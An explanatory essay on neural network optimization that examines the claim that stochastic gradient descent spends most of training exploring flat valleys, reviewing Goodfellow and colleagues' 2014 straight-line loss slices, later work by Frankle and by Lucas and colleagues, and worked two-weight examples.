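# Does stochastic gradient descent spend its time exploring flat valleys? The evidence for and against

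## Training as movement on a loss surface, and three claims about it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Given an image, for instance, the network combines the pixel values with the weights, layer by layer, to predict what the image shows. Training adjusts the weights to make such predictions more accurate. Nearly all training uses some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many thousands of steps, each changing every weight slightly to try to reduce the error on a few examples.

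The procedure is simple to write down, but its behavior over a long run is much less obvious. A well-known description comes from *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014), which says that for most of a run SGD is "exploring the flat region at the bottom of the valley". This is the flat-valley picture, in which training meets no serious obstacle, soon reaches a flat valley bottom, and wanders there for the rest of the run. Judging it takes some vocabulary, mainly because "flat" has several meanings, and in high dimensions a region can be flat in one sense but not in another.

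### The loss and the update

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, usually the average of a penalty over all of them. Once the examples are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so one can picture it as the height of a surface, called the loss surface, over a space with one axis per weight. If the network has two weights, this surface is an ordinary landscape. A training run is the path of one point across the surface, even when the network has a million weights and the space has a million dimensions.

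The gradient at a point is the list of slopes there, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss fastest. Full-batch gradient descent repeats that step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t), \qquad L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(w)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient. The learning rate $\eta$ is a positive number that scales the step.

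Every full-batch step requires a pass through the whole training set, which is slow. SGD instead estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a random sample $S_t$ of $B$ examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

*Lecture 8*, from Grosse's University of Toronto course notes, gives about 100 as a typical minibatch size $B$. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 examples and minibatches of 100, SGD takes 500 steps per epoch, while full-batch gradient descent takes one.

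The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it on almost every step. This difference is the minibatch noise. Grosse shows in *CSC321 Lecture 7* that its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so a batch four times larger halves the typical error. The learning rate scales the whole step, including the noise, so an experimenter can change how much the noise moves the weights by adjusting either the batch size or the learning rate.

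### Minima, saddles and curvature

A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum if every small move from it raises the loss. It is a saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass, if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The global minimum is the lowest point of the whole surface. Saddles arise easily in neural networks. If two units in the same layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, every update changes them identically, and they can never learn different things. A small random difference at the start is enough to let them drift apart, so practitioners begin training from random weights.

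A barrier is a stretch of a path on which the loss rises before it falls again, so whether there is a barrier between two points depends on the path taken. A hiker who walks straight from one valley to the next may have to climb a ridge that a longer route goes around, and in a million dimensions there are many longer routes.

The gradient describes slope; the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the slope changes. For a small displacement $d$ from weights $w$,

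$$L(w + d) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

The curvature along a direction $v$ of length one is $v^\top H v$. The Hessian has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and the curvatures along them are its eigenvalues. The surface bends upward along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and downward along one with a negative eigenvalue. A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and others negative. If some are zero and the rest positive, the Hessian alone is not enough to tell whether the point is a local minimum. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

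The Hessian of the loss for a network with a million weights has a million eigenvalues. According to Grosse's *Taylor Approximations*, during training there are usually some large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and a great many at zero, because many combinations of weights hardly affect the network's output.

### Four meanings of "flat"

Two weights are enough to show most of the trouble. Take the loss

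$$L(w_1, w_2) = 50\,w_1^2 + 0.005\,w_2^2$$

The curvature is 100 along $w_1$ and 0.01 along $w_2$, so the surface is a long, narrow trough with steep walls on either side of the line $w_1 = 0$ and a gentle slope along that line towards the minimum at $(0, 0)$.

Suppose full-batch gradient descent starts at $(0.1, 10)$, where each weight contributes 0.5 to a loss of 1, and uses a learning rate of 0.015. Each step multiplies $w_1$ by $1 - 0.015 \times 100 = -0.5$, so the point jumps from one wall to the other and halves its distance from the middle. After ten steps, $w_1$ contributes less than a millionth to the loss. Each step multiplies $w_2$ by 0.99985, so ten steps take it from 10 to about 9.985. Halving the remaining loss takes roughly 2,300 more steps. A much larger learning rate would not help, because above 0.02 the jumps between the walls would grow instead of shrinking.

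The loss in this run drops abruptly, then falls slowly for thousands of steps because the point is moving in one direction down a very shallow slope. The point does no exploring, yet the loss curve looks just like a quick descent followed by a long exploration of a valley floor.

If flat means having a small gradient, only parts of the trough are flat. At $(0, 10)$ the gradient has length 0.1, but at $(0.1, 10)$, a tenth of a unit up the wall, it has length 10. The point $(0, 10)$ lies on the valley floor, where the loss is the lowest that can be reached by moving only across the valley, along its steep directions. Minibatch noise can keep pushing the weights up the walls, where the gradient is large even if the floor slopes gently.

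"Flat" can also mean low curvature in every direction, which is the same as low sharpness as long as no direction curves strongly downward. By this definition, the trough is not flat anywhere, even at the minimum $(0, 0)$, where the gradient is zero but the curvature along $w_1$ is still 100. A tilted plane is flat by this definition, however steep it is, because it has no curvature.

Low curvature in most directions is a weaker property. If we add 998 more weights to the example, each with curvature 0.01, then 999 of the thousand directions are nearly flat and the average curvature is about 0.11. But a step along $w_1$ still raises the loss as much as it did before, and the curvature in that direction still limits the learning rate.

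Finally, people call a surface flat when the loss changes little along a chosen line. A straight-line slice is the loss along the straight line between two settings of the weights. In the two-weight trough, the loss rises by 0.5 over a slice that runs ten units from the minimum along $w_2$, and by 5,000 over one of the same length along $w_1$. In the thousand-weight version, a line in a random direction has an expected curvature of about 0.11, roughly 900 times smaller than that of the steepest direction, so a random slice will usually look almost level. The line from the initial to the trained weights is far from random, but it also shows how the loss changes in only one direction.

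### Why local minima and saddle points worried people

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the standard way of computing a network's gradient widely known, and it already named local minima as the method's "most obvious drawback". It also reported that networks very rarely got stuck in bad minima, and did so only when they had just enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections added dimensions to the weight space, which provided paths around the barriers that created the bad minima.

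Theoretical results soon supported the worry. Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, proved that even a network with no hidden layer can have a local minimum that is not global. Their example uses only four weights, a threshold and 125 training examples. The total loss is a sum of terms, and different terms can be lowest at different weights. When the network's output is a linear function of its weights, each squared-error term is convex, or bowl-shaped, and so is their sum. An S-shaped output function removes this convexity, and the sum can then have a second, higher minimum. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1995), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, showed that the number of local minima for one neuron can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

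None of this proved that training would fail on real problems, and Sontag and Sussmann acknowledged that real problems might not share the pathology, but the reputation persisted. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that the unreliable convergence of small early networks helped push researchers towards methods with convex losses, such as kernel machines and boosting. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) gave poor local minima and plateaus as a common explanation for why networks with many layers were hard to train, and pointed to training the layers one at a time beforehand as a remedy.

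By 2014 suspicion had begun to shift to saddle points. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) started from results about random functions of many variables. A point with zero gradient is a minimum only if the surface bends upward in every direction. If the signs of the eigenvalues were like coin tosses, the chance of that would shrink exponentially with the number of weights. The chance is higher at points with lower loss, because their eigenvalues are shifted further towards positive values. Nearly all zero-gradient points at high loss should therefore be saddles, and local minima should have a loss close to that of the global minimum.

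Saddles can delay gradient descent but do not trap it permanently. Along a direction of curvature $-h$, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by $1 + \eta h$. With the learning rate used above and a curvature of $-0.01$, that distance takes about 4,600 steps to double, and from the loss alone, the run appears to have settled in a minimum. Grosse's later notes describe escape from saddles as generally efficient.

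Choromanska and colleagues reached a similarly reassuring result for a model of large networks, in which they found that the number of local minima outside a narrow band just above the global minimum falls exponentially with network size. They conceded that the model's assumptions may be unrealistic, such as the assumption that inputs along different paths through the network are independent. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) demonstrates exceptions by constructing datasets and networks for which gradient descent can end in a clearly suboptimal local minimum.

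### The three claims

Against that background, the flat-valley picture asserts a good deal at once:

1. No serious obstacles lie between the initial weights and the trained ones.
2. Most of the training time passes on flat ground near a minimum.
3. While the weights are on that ground, minibatch noise makes them explore it at random, and this exploration selects flat minima over sharp ones.

Only the claims about obstacles and time are in the 2014 paper, though people often conflate the claim about selection with them. The selection claim appeals to people because they have long hoped that networks at flat minima do better on examples outside the training set.

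Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Even on a surface without barriers, the weights might never reach flat ground if noise held them on the walls of a steep trough until the end of training. A run might also spend its first hundred steps getting around a barrier and its next hundred thousand on flat ground. Spending a long time on flat ground doesn't show that noise selected a flat minimum. The full-batch run described above spent thousands of steps on a shallow floor with no noise and only one minimum to reach. Selection would require only enough noise at the right stage, not most of the run. It might even matter more on a surface full of barriers, where noise could carry the weights out of a sharp basin and into a flat one.

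The three claims need different evidence. The claim about obstacles is tested by measuring the loss along paths. A straight-line slice with no barrier shows that a downhill route exists, though SGD may have taken a different one. If the slice does have a barrier, that rules out only that line as a downhill route.

It is harder to establish where SGD spends its time, and the loss curve is not enough to do so. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that when the loss stays constant for a long while, the weights may be stuck in a flat region, oscillating around a local minimum, or moving around the edge of a large obstacle. Telling these apart requires measuring the gradient, the curvature and the height above the valley floor at many moments during the run.

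Even a complete record of one training run would not be enough to test the selection claim, because it would not show where the weights would have gone without the noise. An experimenter has to change the noise, hold the rest of the training fixed and compare the resulting minima. A theorist can work out the preference for flat minima in a model simple enough to solve. Both need a measure of flatness that allows a fair comparison between networks with quite different weights.

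## The 2014 experiments on straight lines from start to solution

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to know what SGD encounters on the loss surface when it trains a network successfully. It might enter and escape a series of local minima, change speed as it passes a series of saddle points, or follow a narrow ravine that winds down to a low valley. A learning curve, which plots the loss against training time, cannot distinguish these cases, so they measured the loss along a straight line from the starting parameters to the solution.

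They first trained a network in the usual way and kept its initial weights $w_0$ and its trained weights $w_T$. They then computed the loss over the whole training set at

$$w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,w_0 + \alpha\,w_T$$

for a series of values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the network has its initial weights, at $\alpha = 1$ it has its trained weights, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ every weight is halfway between the two. Most of the plots continue to $\alpha = 2$, as far beyond the solution as the start is before it. No training takes place on the line.

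The method can only be used after training, because $w_T$ is unknown until then. Goodfellow and colleagues say that one coarse search along the line would train the network well if the direction were known, and that the main difficulty is finding that direction. A smooth slice therefore does not show how hard it is to find the downhill route from the starting point.

### The slices of seven models

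All seven models came from families that had done well on competitive benchmarks. Three were ordinary layered networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that differed in what each unit computes. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a sigmoid unit passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. ReLUs and sigmoids can saturate, meaning their output stops responding to small changes in the weights, so they seemed more likely than maxout to create obstacles.

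The other four are more varied. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, classifies the color photographs of CIFAR-10. The MP-DBM (multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine) is a generative model of the MNIST digits that can also classify them. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the English text of the Penn Treebank in sequence. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, one after another, with no nonlinear function in between.

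| Model | Data | Loss on the line from start to solution |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | MNIST | Level at first, then a smooth, nearly convex fall |
| ReLU network | MNIST | Smooth fall, including at fine resolution |
| Sigmoid network | MNIST | Smooth fall |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | Low barrier near the start, then a smooth fall |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | A second minimum, with high error, on the way |
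| LSTM | Penn Treebank | Smooth fall |
| Deep linear network | One input and one target | Level at first, then a smooth fall |

The best of the MNIST networks used maxout units and was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and adversarial training, which adds examples altered to mislead the network. This network misclassified an average of 78.2 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 94 without adversarial training. In both versions, the loss changed smoothly along the straight line from start to solution.

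Widely spaced points could miss a narrow ridge, so Goodfellow and colleagues repeated the measurement more finely on a ReLU network. They left out dropout because its random choice of units produces bumps at this resolution. They placed 200 points along the whole line. They placed another 200 in its first hundredth, because identical units have to become different there, and 200 more in its last hundredth, because the weights there encode nearly finished concepts. None of the three sets of points revealed a small obstacle.

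Two models had obstacles on the line. In the convolutional network, the loss rises slightly near the start before it falls. The first version of the paper, posted in December 2014 before Saxe joined as an author, includes a close-up of this barrier that covers only losses from 2.22 to 2.34. The barrier is too low to see on the full plot, whose axis runs to 25. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the initial weights may have been too large. The MP-DBM also started with very large weights, though most of its weights were zero, and its slice has a separate minimum at high error, which SGD passed far around.

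These two exceptions are mild, but they show that an appendix to the paper is wrong to describe the loss as falling smoothly and monotonically along the line for all seven models. The LSTM slice is also limited as evidence about SGD, because the first version plots only the loss on held-out text, which is not the loss SGD minimizes.

Later researchers used the name "monotonic linear interpolation" for the property that the loss never rises along the straight line from initial to trained weights. The property has proved less reliable outside MNIST. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) reports that the loss along this line has a different shape for larger networks, and *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) identifies training choices that break the property.

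### A version with two weights

The deep linear case is simple enough to work by hand. Goodfellow and colleagues take a network with one unit per layer, $y = w_1 w_2 x$, and train it to output 1 when $x = 1$. With squared error, the loss is

$$L(w_1, w_2) = (1 - w_1 w_2)^2$$

The output is linear in $x$ but not in the weights, so the loss surface is not a bowl. It has a saddle at the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 1. Its global minima are all the points on the hyperbola $w_1 w_2 = 1$.

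In this example, training starts at $w_1 = w_2 = 0.1$, close to the saddle, and the solution is the minimum at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. On the straight line between them, both weights equal $w = 0.1 + 0.9\alpha$, and the loss is $(1 - w^2)^2$.

| $\alpha$ | $w$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The second derivative of this slice with respect to $w$ is $12w^2 - 4$. It is about $-3.9$ at the start, so the curve bends downward there. It reaches zero at $w = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$, a little more than halfway along, and rises to 8 at the solution. The slice starts nearly level, drops, and levels off at the bottom, much like the slices of the real networks. It starts nearly level because small random weights always begin near the saddle at the origin.

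The bottom of this slice is flat only in that its slope is zero, as it is at every smooth minimum. The loss curves more strongly there than anywhere else on the line from start to solution. The curvature is zero at $w = 0.577$, where the descent is steepest.

The saddle does not hold the weights for long. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with gradient flow, the version of full-batch gradient descent in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights move continuously. Expanding the motion to second order in time gives

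$$w(t) \approx w(0) - t\,\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 H\,\nabla L$$

with the gradient and Hessian taken at the starting point. The last term points in the direction in which the gradient grows in length, which helps the weights leave along directions of negative curvature. In the two-weight example, $w$ at first grows by a factor of $e$ every half unit of time.

The example also reproduces a result that looks at first like bad news for the claim about obstacles. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same maxout network twice from different random seeds and drew a line between the two solutions, the loss rose in between. Each solution was a separate minimum on that line. The same thing happens with the two-weight minima $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$. Halfway between them lies $(1.25, 1.25)$, where the loss is about 0.32. Yet both points are on the same branch of the hyperbola, and one can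 slide from one to the other without raising the loss at all. (The curvature changes during the slide although the network's output does not, a complication for theories in which training prefers flat minima.)

Nobody had found such a curved route for the maxout network, so the analogy was a conjecture. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the two solutions were equally good and differed only in how they broke the symmetry between units. They added that the solutions might be saddle points that SGD had failed to escape.

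They also plotted the loss along a line from a random point in weight space to a trained solution, found no other minimum on it, and took this as a sign that local minima are rare. This is weak evidence because it covers only one line through a space of enormous dimension, and because the plot's vertical axis in the paper's first version runs to 14,000. An untrained MNIST network has a loss of about 2.3, so a barrier as high as the entire drop in loss during training would be invisible at that scale.

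### SGD leaves the line

SGD's path meets the straight line only at the start and the solution. Appendices in the final version of the paper cover what happens in between, and they considerably complicate the main text's account.

To measure how far SGD strays, Goodfellow and colleagues split the displacement from the initial weights into two parts. If $u$ is the direction of length one from start to solution, then

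$$a(t) = (w_t - w_0)^\top u, \qquad b(t) = \lVert w_t - w_0 - a(t)\,u \rVert$$

Here $a$ is the distance covered along the line and $b$ is the distance from it. Plotting $b$ against $a$ for a training run gives an arc that rises from the start and comes back down at the solution, which makes it look as if SGD were going around an obstacle.

Goodfellow and colleagues warn against reading it that way. As a control, they simulated random walks of 1,000 steps, treated step 900 as the "solution", and made the same plot. In high dimensions these walks also produced smooth arcs, although they involved no loss surface.

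A short calculation explains the shape. In a space with very many dimensions, the steps of a random walk are almost perpendicular to each other, so squared distances add up and the squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. Let $D$ be the distance from the start to the endpoint, which the walk reaches at step $T$. Only the first $t$ steps are common to the partial walk and the complete one, which gives $a \approx D\,t/T$. The remaining squared distance is $b^2 \approx D^2 (t/T)(1 - t/T)$. Together these imply

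$$a^2 + b^2 \approx D\,a$$

which is a circle with the line from start to endpoint as its diameter. A random walk therefore traces a semicircle and is furthest from the line, by $D/2$, when it is halfway through.

Goodfellow and colleagues found similar curves for gradient descent on an artificial convex problem with 100,000 dimensions. Changing the learning rate or the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, mainly changed the height of the arc, so the height is the informative part. For the maxout network on MNIST, they report that the line captures at least two thirds of the norm, or length, of the weight vector throughout training.

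The length of a displacement is a poor guide to its effect on the loss. At the point $(0.1, 10)$ in the steep-walled trough described earlier, the two weights contribute equally to the loss, although one displacement is a hundred times longer than the other. A small departure from the line may therefore take SGD to a point with a very different loss.

They looked for obstacles between the main line and SGD's actual path by computing the loss along further lines, each running from a point SGD visited to the nearest point on the main line. They joined these slices into a three-dimensional picture with $a$ and $b$ as the horizontal axes. For the LSTM, most of the feedforward networks and a linear network with ten weight matrices, the picture resembles the two-weight surface, with downward curvature near the start, upward curvature near the solution and no obstacles.

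The adversarially trained maxout network differs in that a low but very steep obstacle separates SGD's path from the straight line. The obstacle confines SGD to what Goodfellow and colleagues call a "narrow canyon", so SGD could not reach the smooth slope seen in the slice along that line. This is the best-performing MNIST network in the paper, and its slice appears in the first figure. Goodfellow and colleagues write in the caption that the network does not appear to need "to thread a narrow and winding ravine". The two statements are compatible only because the caption is about whether a ravine is necessary, and a route without one exists even though SGD did not take it.

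In these pictures, the direction away from the line is different for every point on the path, so they do not show a single plane through weight space. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a real plane, chosen at random through the solution, the loss hardly varied across it and the path of SGD looked complicated and noisy. The pictures based on the line bring out variation in the loss but suppress variation in the path, which limits what they can show about whether SGD wanders or heads steadily somewhere.

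### How a slice and a learning curve became a claim about time

The sentence about SGD "exploring the flat region at the bottom of the valley" appears in the discussion of the maxout network. It was already in the first version, which didn't include the three-dimensional pictures or the canyon, and it didn't change when the appendices were added.

Its evidence is two plots for this network. One shows the loss along the straight line from start to solution, which falls smoothly and levels off near the solution. The other is the learning curve, which covers about 200 epochs, with nearly all of the improvement in the first few. If "few" means five, more than 97% of the run took place after the loss had mostly stopped falling.

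The slice plots loss against position on the line, and the learning curve plots loss against training time, so neither shows where SGD is at a given time. Combining them means assuming that when SGD has a certain loss, it is near the point on the line with the same loss. That assumption can fail because many points share the same loss. In the two-weight example, a loss of 0.04 occurs on the line at $w_1 = w_2 \approx 0.89$, where the gradient has a length of about 0.5, but also at $(8, 0.1)$, where the gradient is more than six times as long. In a network with a million weights, the settings that share a given loss typically form a surface of 999,999 dimensions, and the line crosses it at perhaps one point.

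The canyon makes the assumption especially doubtful for the adversarially trained network. SGD may have spent its later epochs on the canyon's floor or partway up its walls, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. How flat the loss looks along the line also depends on the plot's scale. On an axis from 0 to 2.5, the last part of the slice looks level, and Goodfellow and colleagues switched to a logarithmic axis in one figure to make differences at the bottom easier to see.

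"Exploring" is a stronger claim still, because it suggests that the weights visit different places without heading anywhere in particular. Neither plot shows whether this happens, since the full-batch run in the trough had the same kind of learning curve without any wandering.

Goodfellow and colleagues were more cautious about why progress slows. In the first version they blamed poor conditioning, meaning that curvature differs greatly between directions. They wrote that SGD moves slowly over a plateau that is flat in most directions, and that a higher learning rate would only increase the error because some directions still lead uphill. The final version drops this account of the plateau and offers two possible causes, poor conditioning and noise in the gradient estimate. Neither version reports measurements of the Hessian or the noise.

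A learning curve can flatten because noise is keeping the weights up on the valley walls, or because the weights are already on the valley floor and creeping along it. A sudden cut in the learning rate should have a different effect in each case. If noise is the cause, the loss should fall quickly, because smaller steps let the weights settle. If the weights are already on the floor, the cut should just slow them down.

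### The share of time depends on when training stops

Even with perfect knowledge of where the weights are, "most of the time" is a slippery quantity. The two-weight example shows why. Under gradient flow from $w_1 = w_2 = 0.1$, the weights stay equal and follow the straight line exactly, according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(1 - w^2), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{w^2}{1 - w^2} = \frac{e^{4t}}{99}$$

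Close to the minimum, the remaining distance $1 - w$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-4t}$, so each tenfold reduction takes the same time, about $\ln(10)/4 \approx 0.58$ units.

If "near the bottom" means that $w$ is within 0.1 of the solution, where the loss is below 0.04, the weights get there at time 1.51. The fraction of the run they spend there depends on when the experimenter stops training.

| Stop when $1 - w$ reaches | Total time | Share of time near the bottom |
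|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.12 | 29% |
| 0.001 | 2.70 | 44% |
| 0.0001 | 3.28 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 4.43 | 66% |

The surface and the motion are the same in every row. An experimenter can bring the share as close to 100% as desired by running longer, because the weights keep approaching the minimum without reaching it. The share also depends on the choice of threshold and the starting point. Weights that start closer to the saddle take longer to leave it, which lowers the share.

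The effect is stronger for the loss that classifiers usually use. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Bengio, Courville and Goodfellow point out in their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* that this loss can come arbitrarily close to zero when the network classifies every training example correctly, but can never equal zero. The loss surface then has no lowest point, and increasing the weights can lower the loss indefinitely.

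A loss with a single weight, $L(w) = e^{-w}$, behaves similarly. If the loss starts at 1, gradient flow brings it to $1/(1 + t)$ at time $t$. It reaches 0.1 at time 9, 0.01 at time 99 and 0.001 at time 999, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the previous one. A run that ends at a loss of 0.01 has spent 91% of its time below 0.1, and one that ends at 0.001 has spent 99%. The weight increases throughout, and the loss has no minimum.

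The late share of the MNIST run therefore depends partly on the 200 epochs plotted and the rule for ending training. That rule was usually early stopping, which ends a run when the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. If the same run had ended at epoch 10, about half of it would have come after the first five epochs. The claim about time could still be informative if it compared the late phase with something else, such as the distance the weights travel or the change in what the network can do, but the 2014 version makes no such comparison.

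### What the experiments left open

Goodfellow and colleagues state several reservations about the claim that there are no obstacles, and more of them appear in the final version of their paper than in the first. In the first version, they answered all three opening questions with a plain no and held that networks usually need only descend a single slope. In the final version, they say definitive answers are difficult, describe their evidence as strongly suggestive, and allow that SGD may enter regions with more exotic structure than the straight line has.

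They also point out that their slices use the loss summed over all training examples, while SGD uses only a few at each step. The surfaces for individual minibatches could contain obstacles that disappear in the sum.

Their choice of models poses a larger problem. Every network in the study performed well, in most cases with settings that earlier researchers had tuned. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this search may have selected problems that are easy for SGD. They could not tell whether network loss surfaces in general lack obstacles or whether SGD works well only when obstacles are absent. The study includes no failed runs, which would have helped to separate these two explanations. They suspected that very large networks are easier to fit, which would make size one reason for the smooth slices.

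### The textbook's version

Goodfellow restated the result two years later with new co-authors, including Bengio. In the caption to a picture adapted from the 2014 work, they write that training spends most of its time "traversing the relatively flat valley of the cost function". They have replaced "exploring" with "traversing", which implies a journey from one side to the other, and now call the valley only "relatively" flat. They write that the slow progress may be due to noise in the gradient, poor conditioning, or the need to follow a curving path around a tall "mountain" in the picture.

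The mountain is a new claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the original paper. According to that paper's caption to the maxout learning curve, the lack of progress did not appear to come from moving around obstacles. Later in the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues drop the "perhaps" and describe the path as spending most of its time tracing a wide arc around a mountain-shaped structure. They credit the 2014 paper with the argument that the length of the path accounts for much of the training time. But a random walk also produces a semicircle in such pictures, and the appendices had called the arc's shape uninformative. The picture may therefore show real high ground beside the path, but it cannot show that SGD curved because of it.

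The same chapter, *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, plots the length of the gradient over roughly 250 epochs of training a convolutional network that detects objects. The gradient grows throughout, while the error on held-out images falls to a low level. Some of the growth may be minibatch noise, because the plot uses only one gradient evaluation per epoch. Still, there is no sign of the network settling where the gradient is small, which counts against one meaning of "flat". Bengio and colleagues conclude that training often does not reach a minimum, a saddle or any other point of zero gradient.

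They explain how progress can slow down anyway. For a step of learning rate $\eta$ against the gradient $g$, the quadratic approximation of the loss gives

$$L(w - \eta g) \approx L(w) - \eta\, g^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

The first correction is the decrease in loss from moving downhill, and the second is the increase caused by curvature along the step. According to the chapter, $g^\top g$ often barely shrinks during training while $g^\top H g$ grows more than tenfold. The learning rate then has to shrink to keep the second term from cancelling the first, so training becomes slow where the loss surface is steep and strongly curved.

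## Straight-line slices in later networks

Most of the 2014 slices came from small networks trained on MNIST, an easy dataset by later standards. Six years later, in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Jonathan Frankle repeated the experiment on four networks. These were a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The number in each name is the network's number of layers. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, while a ResNet (residual network) adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so signals can bypass the block.

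Frankle computed the loss at 100 evenly spaced points between the initial and trained weights. He used only test images, because so many passes through ImageNet's training set would have taken too much computation. SGD lowers the training loss, so his slices are slightly indirect evidence about the surface it moves on.

On MNIST, Frankle got the same result as in 2014, but in the larger VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the loss stays close to its initial value along most of the line and drops only near the trained weights. In ResNet-50, he could not detect any drop before the very last point. Even 99% of the way along the line, the network does no better than guessing. The loss hardly ever rises, with only small bumps in the two ResNets, so these larger networks nearly have the monotonic linear interpolation property, but they show almost none of the smooth slope seen on MNIST.

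The flat part of ResNet-50's slice is in the wrong place for the flat-valley picture. The 2014 slice of the maxout network levelled off at the bottom, next to the solution, whereas ResNet-50's stays at the loss of an untrained network and falls only in the last hundredth of the line. This also undermines the practice of inferring SGD's position from its loss, because it would imply that SGD has to cover 99% of the distance to the solution before its loss improves at all.

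### Lines that start a little later

Frankle also drew lines to the trained weights from points that SGD had reached during the run. On MNIST these lines have no barriers. In VGG-16 and ResNet-20, a barrier appears on lines that start at about step 16 of 62,560, and in ResNet-50 at about step 256 of 112,590. The barriers disappear on lines that start after about 2,000 steps in ResNet-20 (3% of the run), 8,000 in VGG-16 (13%) and 50,000 in ResNet-50 (44%).

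Frankle suggests that SGD may make poor choices in its first steps that complicate the rest of the run, or that the line from the initial weights may be "in some sense trivial", because an untrained network is so bad that little can be worse. The second explanation fits the plateaus well. If a line starts at the level of guessing and runs along a plateau at that level, it meets no barrier. After a few steps of training, the starting point is lower, so a line that crosses the same plateau has to climb to reach it.

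### When the loss rises along the line

In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues used the largest rise in loss between any two points on the line to measure how badly a network breaks the property. They trained many networks, computed the training loss at 50 points on each line, and found that a large learning rate, an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, and batch normalization each often break the property. Adam is a variant of SGD that gives every weight its own step size. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread over a minibatch.

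The three choices interact. Among classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images), 71% of the SGD configurations with a learning rate of 1.0 had a slice that was not monotonic. All of these configurations used batch normalization, and the four without it had only monotonic slices. At learning rates of 0.03 and below, every SGD slice was monotonic. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with Adam had non-monotonic slices 3.2 times as often as those trained with SGD, and the largest rise averaged 0.626 with Adam and 0.016 with SGD.

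The results for residual networks on CIFAR-10 show that the initial weights matter too. In the middle two rows, each block starts out passing its input on unchanged. Fixup scales the initial weights in a way that makes normalization unnecessary.

| Normalization and initial weights | Not monotonic with SGD | Not monotonic with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, standard start | 54% | 77% |
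| Batch normalization, blocks start unchanged | 0% | 27% |
| No normalization, blocks start unchanged | 0% | 20% |
| No normalization, Fixup | 11% | 4% |

Adam does not always prevent a monotonic slice. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, a 2026 study of networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation, found monotonic slices in all 60 runs with Adam. The runs covered three kinds of initial weights and two forms of the loss.

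Lucas and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate may carry the weights over a real barrier early in the run, but their networks with non-monotonic slices trained without significant difficulty. When they switched from SGD to Adam partway through a run, the weights travelled much further and the outputs along the line became much less straight, yet the training loss showed no significant spike. The weights therefore seem more likely to have gone around a barrier than over it.

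### Why the property usually holds

Lucas and colleagues explain the property by looking at the network's outputs instead of its weights. As $\alpha$ increases, the outputs for a single training example trace a curve $z(\alpha)$ in a space with one axis per output. Suppose the trained network fits the example exactly, so that the curve ends at the target $z^*$, and let the loss be the squared distance $\lVert z - z^* \rVert^2$. They prove that if the curve's direction turns by a total of less than 90 degrees, the loss falls all the way along it.

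They picture a person standing inside a round bowl who wants to climb before reaching the bottom. To gain height, the person has to head at least 90 degrees away from the bottom, then turn back by at least as much to reach it.

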